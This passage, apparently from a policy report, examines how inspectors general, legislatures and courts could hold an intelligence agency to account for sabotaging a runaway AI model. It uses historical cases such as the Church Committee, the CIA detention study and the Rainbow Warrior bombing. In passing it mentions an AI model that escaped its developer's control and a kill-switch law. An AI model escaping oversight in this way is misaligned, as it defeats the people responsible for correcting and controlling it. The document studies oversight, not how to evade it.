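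The director can also block Fox's investigations on national security grounds. In November 2026 the director, Jay Clayton, was also due to take temporary charge of the White House cyber office (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*). If a cyberattack on an AI system went wrong while he held both posts, he might have helped set the policy behind it and could stop Fox from investigating.

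If Cyber Command carried out the attack, the Pentagon's inspector general would be responsible for investigating any wrongdoing. That office's staff fell from 1,874 in 2024 to 1,616 in 2026, according to Pasternak's figures. The Department of Homeland Security would order shutdowns under the AI Kill Switch Act. Its inspector general told Congress in March 2026 that the department had denied or withdrawn access to at least eight databases. *Oversight diminished* (2026), from the Partnership for Public Service, found that inspectors general across the Cabinet departments are completing fewer audits and investigations.

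The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a five-seat body that reviews counterterrorism, has fared worse. It needs three members to do most of its work. Trump dismissed two in January 2025 while a third was leaving, so only one remained. The Record reported that staff could continue existing projects, but the board could not open or close any. A judge overturned the dismissals in May 2025, but the D.C. Circuit appeals court suspended that ruling on 1 July in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025).

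The appeals court then waited for the Supreme Court to decide a similar case. On 29 June 2026 the justices held that the president can fire members of independent federal agencies without cause, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Trump v. Slaughter*. In November, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) still urged the appeals court to side with the board's dismissed members. Even with all its seats filled, the board might have no authority over the agency, because a runaway AI is not obviously a matter of counterterrorism.

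*The Case for More Independent and Effective Inspectors General* (Eichenthal, Lang and Feldman, 2026) calls for stronger legal protection of the office. For a secret agency, the most useful protection would probably be a rule that a dismissal takes effect only after the 30 days have passed. Without that rule, an improper dismissal could end an investigation that nobody outside the agency knew about.

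### The Church Committee

Permanent oversight of intelligence agencies in the United States grew out of an investigation by senators who had no established right to see the agencies' files. In December 1974 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had spied on Americans who opposed the Vietnam War. The next month the Senate set up a temporary committee under Frank Church, a Democrat from Idaho. The committee had about 150 staff, and over 15 months it interviewed some 800 people and examined about 110,000 documents.

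The committee found at least eight CIA plots to kill Castro between 1960 and 1965, some involving the Mafia. The CIA had opened nearly a quarter of a million letters, and the NSA had collected copies of millions of telegrams from American companies. The FBI had sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that he took as an invitation to kill himself. The committee also learned that a CIA scientist had kept about 11 grams of shellfish poison, enough to kill thousands of people, after President Nixon ordered the government to destroy such weapons. A service that captured a dangerous AI model might be just as reluctant to delete it.

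The senators could not establish whether any president had ordered the murders. CIA officers had discussed them in vague language, partly so that presidents could deny knowing about them. A written finding makes such denial harder, although a broad one still allows some of it.

The investigation led to lasting changes. The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. President Ford banned political assassination in 1976, and in 1978 Congress required court approval for most foreign intelligence wiretaps inside the United States. Defenders of the CIA thought the publicity had done serious damage. Some blamed the investigators for the December 1975 murder of Richard Welch, the CIA's chief in Athens, but the investigators had not revealed his name, which a magazine had already published.

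Church's investigators had unusual advantages because Watergate had weakened the presidency and journalists had already found part of the story. Even so, the public did not learn of the plots against Castro until 10 to 15 years after they happened.

### The Senate study of CIA detention

In December 2007 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. Senate Intelligence Committee staff read the written records of what the tapes had shown, and in March 2009 the committee voted 14–1 to examine the whole detention programme.

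The staff worked from more than six million pages of CIA messages, emails, memos and interview transcripts. They did not conduct their own interviews with CIA officers, because the Justice Department had reopened a criminal inquiry and the CIA would not make its employees talk while they might face prosecution. The committee's Republicans withdrew from the study in 2009, partly for this reason. The inquiry ended in 2012 without charges.

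The study, more than 6,700 pages long, is still secret, but the committee published a summary of about 500 pages in December 2014. The staff counted 119 prisoners, although the CIA had been telling people there were fewer than 100. At least 26 of the 119 did not meet the CIA's own standard for detention, and interrogators had used the harsh methods on at least 39. The staff also compared 20 of the CIA's most prominent examples of success with the messages written at the time, and concluded that all 20 were wrong in some fundamental way, often because the CIA already had the information or got it from another source.

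In its 2013 reply, the CIA admitted that it had been unprepared to hold prisoners and had failed to discipline officers for serious mistakes. But it denied deliberately misleading Congress or the White House. It said that prisoners who were harshly interrogated had given information that helped stop attacks, and that nobody could know whether other methods would have produced it. Former directors complained that the investigators had never interviewed them.

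The complaint about interviews matters more for the charge of deliberate deception than for the figures. Investigators can use files to count prisoners and check when a piece of information first appeared, but files are weaker evidence of what an official believed or said in a briefing. The committee could have asked for interviews again after the criminal inquiry ended, but by then the study was nearly finished.

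### The CIA searches the committee's files

The CIA would not send its files to the Senate. Committee staff had to read them in a building the CIA rented in Virginia, on computers the CIA supplied. The CIA had agreed to stay out of the committee's part of the network, except for technical support. According to Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chair, CIA personnel nevertheless removed about 870 documents or pages in February 2010 and about 50 more that May.

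The staff later found drafts of an internal review for Leon Panetta, then the CIA's director, that agreed with some of their criticisms. The two sides dispute whether the CIA meant to hand over the drafts. In January 2014 CIA employees searched the committee's part of the network to find out how the staff got them. A senior CIA lawyer also asked the Justice Department to consider whether the staff had committed a crime. Feinstein pointed out that the study mentioned this lawyer by name more than 1,600 times.

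John Brennan, the CIA's director, at first denied that his agency had hacked the Senate. In July 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that five employees had improperly accessed the committee's files, and that the request for a criminal investigation rested on inaccurate information. Brennan apologised to the committee's leaders. But a review board he appointed decided in January 2015 that the five had acted reasonably under unclear rules and recommended no punishment.

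The senators could not have investigated the search themselves, as the inspector general did, because the evidence was in the CIA's computer logs. The CIA was able to search the committee's files because it owned the computers they were on. Investigators of a new agency would be safer keeping copies of the files on their own machines, which the agency's staff could not access. That might increase the risk of a leak, but it would make it much harder for the agency to remove evidence or see what the investigators had noticed.

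### How an employee can reach Congress

An employee who sees something wrong can start an investigation without waiting for a committee to take an interest. For a serious matter that involves secrets, American law provides a route through the intelligence community's inspector general:

1. The employee reports an "urgent concern", which can be a serious abuse or breach of the law in an intelligence activity, or a lie to Congress about one. A disagreement about policy doesn't count.
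2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. If it does, it goes to the Director of National Intelligence.
3. The director has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees.
4. If the inspector general doesn't find it credible, the employee can still go to the committees, but must first notify the director and follow the director's instructions for contacting them securely.

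No court can review what the inspector general or the director does at any of these steps.

In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained that Trump had pressed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, to investigate Joe Biden, who was then running against him. Michael Atkinson, the intelligence community's inspector general, found the complaint credible and sent it to the acting director of national intelligence, Joseph Maguire, within the 14 days the law allowed. Maguire consulted the Justice Department instead of passing the complaint on to Congress. On 3 September the department's lawyers advised that the complaint was not an urgent concern, because the president's phone call was not an intelligence activity under the director's authority. Six days later Atkinson told the House Intelligence Committee that a complaint existed, without revealing what it was about.

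Under pressure from Congress and the press, the government gave the committees the complaint on 25 September, 44 days after the officer filed it. The House impeached Trump in December, and the Senate later acquitted him.

In April 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, published documents that she said exposed a conspiracy. According to ODNI's *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* (2026), Inspector General Atkinson interviewed only four people, relied on second-hand accounts and never asked for the record of the call. The complainant had also hidden an earlier contact with Democratic committee staff. The last criticism is fair, but the others are weaker because the law gives an inspector general only two weeks to judge whether a complaint appears credible, and the White House's own record of the call showed Trump asking Zelensky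 to look into Biden. CNN reported that Atkinson's reputation had persuaded some sceptical legislators to take the complaint seriously.

Trump dismissed Atkinson in April 2020. Six years later, Gabbard's office asked the Justice Department to consider criminal charges over the complaint, as the Washington Examiner's *ODNI files criminal referrals for ex-inspector general and whistleblower* (2026) reported. Anyone deciding whether to forward a complaint about a president will now know what happened to Atkinson.

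Another complaint took much longer to reach Congress. In May 2025 an intelligence employee alleged in a complaint about Gabbard that somebody had restricted a highly secret report "for political purposes", Bertrand reported for CNN. The Gang of Eight first saw the complaint on 2 February 2026, almost nine months later. Fox blamed the delay on the complaint's complexity, a government shutdown and the change of inspectors general, according to the Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for ‘political purposes’*. Gabbard denied hiding the complaint and said it had to stay in a safe because its contents were so sensitive.

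Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, said the law allowed only 21 days (PBS, *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard as Democrats question time it took*). That deadline applies only if the inspector general finds the complaint credible. But Warner and the senior House Democrat Jim Himes pointed out in a letter (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) that the director must tell even an employee whose complaint is not found credible how to reach the committees. Three weeks after the Gang of Eight saw the complaint, Gabbard still had not told the employee how to do this. Her office also refused to show the eight the secret report behind the complaint, citing executive privilege, which protects a president's confidential discussions.

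An employee of the agency could face the same obstacles. The agency's lawyers might argue that sabotage ordered by the president is not an intelligence activity, or that worrying about hospitals is a disagreement about policy. The employee could not ask a judge to decide. Even if everybody obeyed the rules, the 21 days would last 14 times as long as the example operation.

### The case of Jeffrey Sterling

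In March 2003, former CIA officer Jeffrey Sterling went directly to staff of the Senate Intelligence Committee and told them that Operation Merlin might have helped Iran. He had been in charge of the Russian scientist in the operation, which gave Iran flawed nuclear designs. The staff had clearances, and prosecutors never charged him over the meeting. The CIA had dismissed him in 2002, after he accused it of racial discrimination. Courts threw out his lawsuit over the discrimination because a trial would have exposed secrets.

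The following month the journalist James Risen told the CIA that he was preparing a story about the operation. The White House persuaded the *New York Times* not to print it, but Risen described the operation in his 2006 book. In 2010 prosecutors charged Sterling with telling Risen about it.

The prosecutors argued that Sterling was angry with the CIA and had given Risen a misleading account of a careful operation, endangering the scientist and destroying a rare way of slowing Iran's programme. They had records of calls and emails between the two men, some from the weeks around the Senate meeting. None of the messages contained the secret, and no witness had heard Sterling reveal it. Risen refused to name his sources. Sterling's lawyers said that he had used the proper channel and that other people, including Senate staff, could have been the source.

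A jury convicted Sterling in January 2015, and the judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison. An appeals court overturned one of the nine counts in 2017 and upheld the others. Sterling has always denied the leak.

The government is right that telling cleared Senate staff about an operation doesn't entitle anyone to tell a reporter. If the jury was right, Sterling broke the law, however good his reasons. But his supporters have a point that other officers might now think it safer to say nothing. Going to the Senate put on record that he knew about the operation and objected to it, which made him an obvious suspect when the story came out. An anonymous complaint would offer little protection in a small compartment, where perhaps only one officer had been in the room.

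### AI tools for overseers

One person reading 400 pages a day, 250 days a year, would need 60 years to read the six million pages that the Senate's investigators had. An AI model could search them in far less time and pick out messages that contradicted what the CIA had told Congress. It could also search the logs of an AI agent that had taken tens of thousands of actions, which no committee's staff could do by hand.

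Overseers may not know how to use such tools or judge the agency's own. Duncan warns in *We need to stop the spies abusing Silicon Valley’s runaway AI* that they may have little or no experience of examining AI in national security work. She describes their problem using the legal scholar Ashley Deeks's term "double black box", meaning an algorithm that is hard to explain inside an organisation that is hard to see into.

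In August 2026 OpenAI promised democratic oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its products (*Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, 2026). It also planned to test tools over the following year that let authorised reviewers see what information went into an AI-assisted decision, what came out and which other software the AI used. The tools are meant to work with other companies' models "where feasible". OpenAI says that people must still judge whether the government acted lawfully, and that the overseers, not the company, will control the evidence and findings.

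OpenAI also sells AI to the people these bodies oversee. According to OpenAI, its first Pentagon contract under its government programme was worth up to $200 million. That is 40 times what it is offering overseers. Under a later agreement with the Pentagon, OpenAI staff with security clearances stay involved in how the military uses its models. An overseer might therefore use OpenAI's tools to investigate a mistake that OpenAI's model or staff had helped to cause. The company would have a commercial reason to want the overseer to blame somebody else.

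Overseers who checked the agency's decision with the same model the agency had used could repeat its mistake. This is more likely than OpenAI rigging a tool. There is no evidence that the company would do that, and a crude attempt would be a foolish risk. The conflict of interest would be even greater if the escaped AI were OpenAI's own, as it was in July 2026.

Refusing the help would leave many overseers with nothing comparable. It would be better for legislatures to pay for the tools themselves and use at least two suppliers. They could also test each tool first on an old case whose facts are already established. For example, a tool would fail if it searched the CIA's detention files and found only 98 prisoners.

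No tool can find a message that the agency never wrote down or has withheld. The logs that OpenAI wants reviewers to see exist only if the agency keeps them. A law would have to require the agency to keep these logs and give overseers a copy that agency staff can't alter.

### The example operation

Suppose the officer releases the code at hour 30, the AI stops, and a hospital loses its records. The hospital's staff would know within minutes that something was wrong, and would probably suspect criminals demanding a ransom. The agency might not know the hospital was affected unless it was still watching the network.

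An American inspector general would most likely hear about the wrongdoing from someone inside the agency. If the officer reported the backup schedule as soon as they were safely home, the inspector general could start investigating within days, unless the head of the agency blocked it. A complaint made through the legal route should reach the intelligence committees within three weeks if the inspector general finds it credible, though recent complaints have taken six weeks and almost nine months. The president must also tell the committees about significant failures in covert actions, but the agency might report this one as a success because the AI had stopped.

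In Britain, the commissioner's inspectors would probably see the minister's authorisation at their next routine visit, which could be months away. The file would include the engineers' predictions about the hospitals, but it would include what actually happened only if somebody had found out and added it.

A Canadian agency would have to report the results of the operation to its minister within 90 days of the authorisation expiring, and send the review agency a copy. An authorisation can last a year, so the reviewers might wait 15 months for the report. The Dutch CTIVD could learn of the damage soonest, because it can inspect the services' systems directly while an operation is running. If its power to halt cyber operations covered this one, it could have ordered the officer to leave when the schedule was discovered.

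None of these bodies would normally contact a foreign hospital to ask whether it had been harmed. The hospital's own engineers, or a security company they hired, might find the agency's code on the damaged servers before any overseer opened the file. They would know somebody had attacked the data centre, but not which government had sent the officer.

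## Courts, penalties and redress after the fact

If the hospital's engineers traced the attack to the right government, courts could punish the officials responsible, the government's own judges could order it to pay, or the host country could make a claim against it under international law. The hospital and its patients might also receive money without a court ruling. Any of these can happen without the others. France paid for a ship that its spies blew up in New Zealand but never prosecuted the bombers. Italy convicted 26 Americans over an abduction but imprisoned none of them.

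### Officers who followed legal advice

In December 2005 Congress gave American interrogators a defence in case a court later found their methods illegal. The defence, in the U.S. Code's *Detainee Treatment* chapter, applies to both lawsuits and prosecutions, but the law expressly gives no immunity from prosecution. Officials must have authorised the practice and determined at the time that it was lawful. The defence also requires that the interrogator did not know the practice was unlawful and that a person of "ordinary sense and understanding" would not have known either. Relying in good faith on a lawyer's advice is an important factor, but not the only one.

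The defence covers only the detention and interrogation of foreigners whom the government believes to be terrorists, so an officer who destroyed an AI model would have to rely on a less certain defence developed by judges. In 1976 an appeals court overturned the convictions of two men who had burgled a psychiatrist's office for a secret White House unit, because the jury should have been allowed to consider whether the men reasonably believed the operation was authorised. The same court upheld the conviction of John Ehrlichman, the presidential aide who had approved the operation.

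The case for such a defence is that a junior officer can't check the government's legal reasoning and may have to act the same day. The objection is that it can leave nobody responsible. The interrogators could say they had relied on the Justice Department's 2002 memos, and the lawyers who wrote the memos had not carried out the interrogations. The department's ethics office found that two of the lawyers had committed professional misconduct, but a senior official overruled it in 2010 and found only poor judgement.

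The main criminal inquiry into the CIA's treatment of prisoners had this limit from the start. When Attorney General Eric Holder assigned it to prosecutor John Durham in August 2009, he said the department would not prosecute anyone who had followed its legal guidance in good faith. Durham therefore looked mostly for interrogators who had gone beyond the approved methods. According to the Justice Department's *Statement of Attorney General Eric Holder on Closure of Investigation*, Durham reviewed the cases of 101 detainees, some of whom had never been in CIA custody, and opened full investigations into two deaths. Press reports identified one of the dead as Gul Rahman, whom the CIA had left half naked and chained to a cold concrete floor in Afghanistan.

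Holder closed both investigations in August 2012 without charges, because the admissible evidence would not have been enough for a conviction. He said the inquiry did not settle whether the conduct had been proper. The public couldn't judge how hard Durham had tried, because the details stayed secret. The Intercept's *Holder, Too Late, Calls for Transparency on DOJ Torture Investigation* (2015) reports that Holder called for the details to be released after he had left office and could no longer order it.

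The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, complained in 2012 that the department had charged nobody and had shut down every lawsuit against officials. There have been exceptions. In 2006 a jury convicted David Passaro, a CIA contractor, of assaulting an Afghan prisoner who later died. In 2017 the two psychologists who had designed the CIA's interrogation methods settled a lawsuit brought by Rahman's family and two former prisoners, on secret terms. The government withheld some evidence in that case but did not ask the court to dismiss it. By then, the Senate's study of CIA detention had made much of the story public.

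### An abduction in Milan

Another government's legal advice does not bind the host country's prosecutors. In February 2003 a CIA team seized Abu Omar, an Egyptian imam with refugee status in Italy, on a street in Milan. The team flew him to Egypt, where interrogators tortured him. Milan prosecutors identified many of the Americans from their mobile phone records and hotel bills.

In 2009 an Italian court convicted 22 CIA agents and a US Air Force colonel in their absence, and an appeals court increased their sentences, most of them to seven years. Diplomatic immunity initially protected three more Americans, but Italian courts later convicted them too, bringing the total to the 26 given by the American Society of International Law (ASIL).

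The Italian intelligence officers accused of helping did better. Successive prime ministers used their power to declare evidence a state secret, even though some of it was already public. The Milan appeals court said this had drawn a "black curtain" across the case and that it couldn't proceed against the officers. Italy's highest criminal court told it to rule again, and it then convicted them. But the highest court quashed those convictions in 2014 after the Constitutional Court sided with the government.

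In 2016 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Italy had violated the rights of Abu Omar and his wife. ANSA's *Human rights court condemns Italy on CIA snatch* (2016) reports that the judges criticised Italy for misusing state secrecy, failing to request the Americans' extradition and pardoning three of them. They ordered Italy to pay Abu Omar €70,000.

The convictions still had some effect, because the Americans risked arrest whenever they travelled. Portuguese police detained one of them, Sabrina De Sousa, at Lisbon airport in 2015. In 2017 she was about to be sent to Italy when Italy's president shortened her sentence so that she could avoid prison.

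### When the evidence is secret

An American judge can stop a lawsuit against the government because the evidence would reveal military or intelligence secrets. This is the state secrets privilege. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Abu Zubaydah and the State Secrets Doctrine* (2022), the modern test comes from *United States v. Reynolds*, a 1953 case:

1. The head of the department that controls the information must consider the matter personally and claim the privilege in writing.
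2. The judge must decide whether there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would expose secrets and harm national security. The judge need not read the evidence to decide this.

In *Reynolds*, the widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash wanted the air force's accident report. The government refused, saying that the aircraft had carried secret equipment, and the Supreme Court accepted this without reading the report. The report, which became public decades later, described poor maintenance and revealed little about the equipment. The families tried to reopen the case, but the courts found no fraud.

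In March 2022 the Supreme Court applied the test to the case of Abu Zubaydah, the prisoner about whom the CIA had sought the 2002 memos. Prosecutors in Poland were investigating whether Polish officials had helped the CIA hold him there, and he wanted the two psychologists to testify. The government objected. The court ruled that the psychologists' answers could amount to official confirmation of a CIA prison in Poland, which would damage cooperation with foreign intelligence services. The location was widely known, but the court said this made no difference because the government had never confirmed it. Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting, said there was no secret left to protect. He thought the psychologists could have used code words for the location and that the government mainly wanted to avoid further embarrassment.

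Gorsuch has the better argument about the prison's location, since the European Court of Human Rights had ruled in 2014 that Poland hosted it. But the majority's concern about foreign partners is harder to dismiss, because an intelligence service that helps in secret may stop helping if an American court can make the CIA's former contractors confirm its role.

The next day, the U.S. Supreme Court considered in *Federal Bureau of Investigation v. Fazaga* (2022) whether Congress had replaced the privilege in surveillance cases. Muslims in California had accused the FBI of spying on their communities illegally. They relied on a law that lets a judge examine secret surveillance records in private to decide whether the surveillance was lawful. The court unanimously held that this law left the privilege intact, because Congress would have had to use clear language to limit it. The court did not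 decide whether the FBI's evidence was privileged. A law creating an AI agency could explicitly limit the privilege, so that judges would at least examine the secret evidence.

Companies can also lose lawsuits when the government claims a national security privilege. Law360's *Gov't Defeats IP Case By Invoking State Secrets Privilege* describes a patent and copyright suit over identification software that the government defeated this way. If the agency destroyed an AI company's model and the company sued, the government could respond with the same claim.

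Some victims can't even reach the argument about the privilege, because they can't show standing, the right to bring the case. A claimant in a federal court needs an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and the court could remedy. In 2013 the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to reject a challenge by lawyers, journalists and campaigners to NSA surveillance. They couldn't prove that the NSA would intercept their messages, because its list of targets was secret. A hospital that lost its records would have an obvious injury but would need evidence that the agency caused it. American law also generally bars claims for damages against the government over injuries suffered abroad.

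### Britain's closed hearings

Complainants in Britain can go to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which decided the Third Direction case about MI5's informants. They don't need to prove that a secret operation took place, because the tribunal can demand the intelligence services' files and check. It often begins with a public hearing where both sides argue whether the alleged conduct would be lawful if it had happened. The tribunal then examines the real facts in private. It can cancel warrants, order the services to destroy records and award compensation.

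This avoids much of the difficulty over standing, but complainants may learn very little. If the tribunal doesn't uphold a complaint, it normally says only that it has made no determination in the complainant's favour, which can mean either that the service did nothing or that it acted lawfully. The tribunal began work in 2000 and first ruled against the intelligence services in 2015. In a police case in 2022, it awarded about £229,000 in damages to Kate Wilson, an environmental activist whom an undercover officer had deceived into a relationship.

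The Justice and Security Act 2013 lets the government show secret evidence to the judge in an ordinary lawsuit without showing it to the person suing. A special advocate, a lawyer with a security clearance, argues for that person in the closed part of the hearing, but generally can't discuss the case with them after reading the evidence.

Ministers argued that without closed hearings they had to pay people whose claims they might have defeated. In 2010 the government settled with 16 former detainees, most of them held at Guantanamo Bay, because fighting the case would have meant disclosing many secret documents. Critics object that a claimant can't correct a false statement they have never seen. Lord Kerr, a Supreme Court judge, warned in 2011 that evidence "insulated from challenge may positively mislead".

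The objection would be especially serious in a case about damaged computers. The agency might tell the judge that its code couldn't have reached the patient records. The hospital's engineers could perhaps disprove this in an hour, but the special advocate couldn't show them the agency's explanation. Even so, a closed hearing gives the hospital a better chance than the American privilege, under which a judge may dismiss the case without anyone testing the agency's account.

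### The bombing of the Rainbow Warrior

On the night of 10 July 1985, two bombs sank the Greenpeace ship Rainbow Warrior at its moorings in Auckland, New Zealand. Fernando Pereira, a Greenpeace photographer, drowned. The ship had been preparing to lead a protest against French nuclear tests in the Pacific.

Two days later New Zealand police questioned a couple posing as Swiss tourists. They were Major Alain Mafart and Captain Dominique Prieur of France's foreign intelligence service, the DGSE. The agents who had placed the bombs escaped.

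France denied responsibility. An official inquiry reported in August that the agents had come only to spy on the ship. French newspapers kept publishing evidence to the contrary, and on 20 September the defence minister resigned and the government dismissed the head of the DGSE. Prime Minister Laurent Fabius admitted two days later that French agents had sunk the ship under orders. According to the Los Angeles Times' *France Admits Greenpeace Ship Bombing*, he said they must be "exempted from blame" because they had only obeyed those orders. David Lange, New Zealand's prime minister, called this "quite absurd". That month, the French authorities arrested several servicemen on suspicion of leaking secrets to the press.

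A New Zealand court did not exempt the agents either. Mafart and Prieur had faced murder charges but pleaded guilty to manslaughter and wilful damage, and in November the chief justice sentenced each to ten years in prison. France wanted them back, and when the two governments could not agree, they asked the UN Secretary-General in June 1986 for a binding ruling. The United Nations' *Case concerning the difference between New Zealand and France* (1990) sets out its terms. France had to apologise and pay New Zealand $7 million. New Zealand had asked for at least $9 million, and France had offered at most $4 million. The agents would spend three years at a French military base on Hao, an isolated Pacific island, which they could leave during that time only if both governments agreed.

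The ruling also required France not to oppose imports of New Zealand butter into Britain or obstruct a trade agreement on lamb. The Christian Science Monitor's *France, New Zealand Try to Bury Rainbow Warrior Affair* reports that Lange later said France had forced the agents' release by threatening these exports. Although New Zealand had the evidence and was holding the agents, France had more economic power.

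Neither agent stayed on Hao for three years. In December 1987, after less than 17 months, France flew Mafart to Paris with severe stomach pains, without waiting for New Zealand's consent. A doctor New Zealand sent found that he was not pretending, but doubted that he had needed an emergency evacuation. France never sent him back. In May 1988 it took home Prieur, who was pregnant, again without New Zealand's agreement.

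New Zealand took the matter to a panel of three arbitrators. In April 1990 they decided, by a majority, that France had been entitled to fly Mafart out for treatment. But they found that France had broken the agreement by failing to return him once he was well enough, by not trying in good faith to get consent for Prieur's departure, and by removing her anyway. They didn't order either agent back, because a majority considered that the three years had ended in July 1989. The only formal penalty was public condemnation. The arbitrators awarded no damages, since New Zealand hadn't asked for any, but recommended that France put $2 million into a fund for friendship between the two countries.

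France compensated Pereira's family, and Greenpeace received a separate arbitration award, which *Part Five of David Robie's backgrounder to French militarisation in the Pacific* puts at $8 million. Nobody who gave the orders went on trial. In an account that *Le Monde* published 20 years after the attack, the DGSE's former head said President François Mitterrand had personally approved it, according to DW's *Greenpeace Marks French Sinking of Ship* (2005). When Swiss police arrested another suspected member of the team in 1991, New Zealand chose not to seek extradition.

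### Paying for someone else's operation

A government that helps another country's spies can be held liable when the spies' own government isn't. On 31 December 2003, Macedonian border police detained Khaled El-Masri, a German citizen whose name resembled that of a terrorist suspect. They held him in a hotel in Skopje for 23 days, then handed him to a CIA team at the airport, which beat and stripped him and flew him to Afghanistan. The CIA realised it had the wrong man but did not release him until May 2004, when it left him on a road in Albania.

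El-Masri sued in the United States. An appeals court dismissed the case in 2007 under the state secrets privilege, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it. German prosecutors obtained arrest warrants for 13 suspected CIA agents, but Germany's government didn't pursue their extradition.

El-Masri had more success against Macedonia at the European Court of Human Rights. Macedonia denied his account, but he had flight records, the results of foreign investigations and a statement from the man who had been Macedonia's interior minister at the time. In *El-Masri v. Macedonia* (2012), the judges decided that his evidence was strong enough to require Macedonia to explain what had happened, and that its explanation was inadequate. They held Macedonia responsible for his detention and for the torture at the airport, because its officials had handed him over and were present when the Americans abused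 him. Macedonia had to pay him €60,000, and it apologised in 2018.

Abu Zubaydah has also received money from countries that helped the CIA. The European court ordered Poland and Lithuania to pay him €100,000 each. In January 2026 Britain settled his claim that its intelligence services had supplied questions for his interrogators. According to The National (2026), the British government had argued that the CIA was responsible for the conduct that mattered most, but the UK Supreme Court's 2023 ruling let his claim proceed. His lawyers called the settlement substantial. The Foreign Office would neither confirm nor deny intelligence matters. The United States, which ran the prisons, has paid him nothing and still holds him at Guantanamo.

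A country that lets an allied AI agency's officer into a data centre may have to answer for what the officer does there, so it has good reason to demand the full plan first.

### Why some victims receive compensation

In August 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed El-Shifa, a medicine factory in Sudan that the US government said was linked to chemical weapons. The evidence was weak, and the owners sued. In 2010 an appeals court refused to consider whether the attack had been justified, because it saw this as a political question outside the courts' role, and the owners received no compensation.

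Less than a year after the El-Shifa attack, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The United States paid $28 million for the building and $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, and the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. China's power probably explains part of the difference between the two responses. But the United States also admitted that bombing the embassy was a mistake, and it has never admitted that about El-Shifa.

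Winning a case doesn't guarantee payment either. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1986 that the United States owed Nicaragua reparations for the covert campaign against it. The United States refused to take part in the rest of the case, and Nicaragua dropped its claim in 1991 after a government friendlier to Washington came to power.

In most of the successful cases, important evidence came from outside the responsible government. New Zealand's police caught two of the French agents, and Italian prosecutors had the phone records. The Libyan dissident Abdul Hakim Belhaj and his wife, Fatima Boudchar, got a British apology in 2018, and Boudchar received £500,000. After Muammar Gaddafi's government fell, researchers in Tripoli had found letters that showed MI6's part in the couple's abduction, and their case depended on those letters. All these operations became public, so they probably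 make accountability look more common than it is.

### The example operation

Suppose the loss of the hospital's records leaves a patient badly injured, because doctors couldn't see which drugs to avoid.

| Who acts | Where | Useful evidence | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital, against the data centre's owner | Host country's courts | The contract and server logs | The owner may not be liable for an attack by a foreign state |
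| The injured patient, against the agency's government | Host country's courts | Medical records and the recovered code | State immunity |
| Prosecutors, against the officer | Host country's courts | Camera footage, entry records, phone data | The officer has gone home |
| The hospital or the AI company | American courts | The agency's files | The state secrets privilege and the bar on foreign claims |
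| The hospital or the AI company | Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal | The agency's files, which only the tribunal can read | Whether the tribunal accepts the claim, and the minister's authorisation |
| The host government, against the agency's government | Negotiation, arbitration or an international court | Any of the evidence above | The other government must usually agree to the process |

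Governments are normally immune from lawsuits in each other's courts, but many countries make an exception for injuries and damage to tangible property on their own territory. The patient might qualify more easily than the hospital, since a court may not treat deleted records as tangible property. The officer's presence in the building would also help, because an agency that only sent software over the internet might be harder to sue. In 2017 an American appeals court dismissed a man's suit against Ethiopia for hacking his computer in Maryland, because part of the wrongdoing happened abroad. In 2022, however, the High Court in London allowed a similar claim against Saudi Arabia to proceed.

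In Britain, section 7 would protect the officer and the agency from liability if the minister's authorisation was valid. The hospital would have to persuade the tribunal that the authorisation was invalid, perhaps by showing that the arrangements for keeping the consequences reasonable had been inadequate. If the host country's own spies had helped the officer get in, the patient might do better to sue them, and in Europe *El-Masri* would be a useful precedent.

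The hospital might recover its losses soonest from an insurer. But since 2023 Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, has required many cyber policies to exclude some state-backed attacks, so proof that a government was responsible could defeat a claim under such a policy.

The maintenance schedule would be the most damaging evidence against the officer. The company could use it to prove that it had planned a backup for that night, and the building's cameras might show the officer reading the notice before plugging in the memory stick. A lawyer's opinion written before the operation would be a poor defence if it assumed that nobody had seen any sign of a backup.
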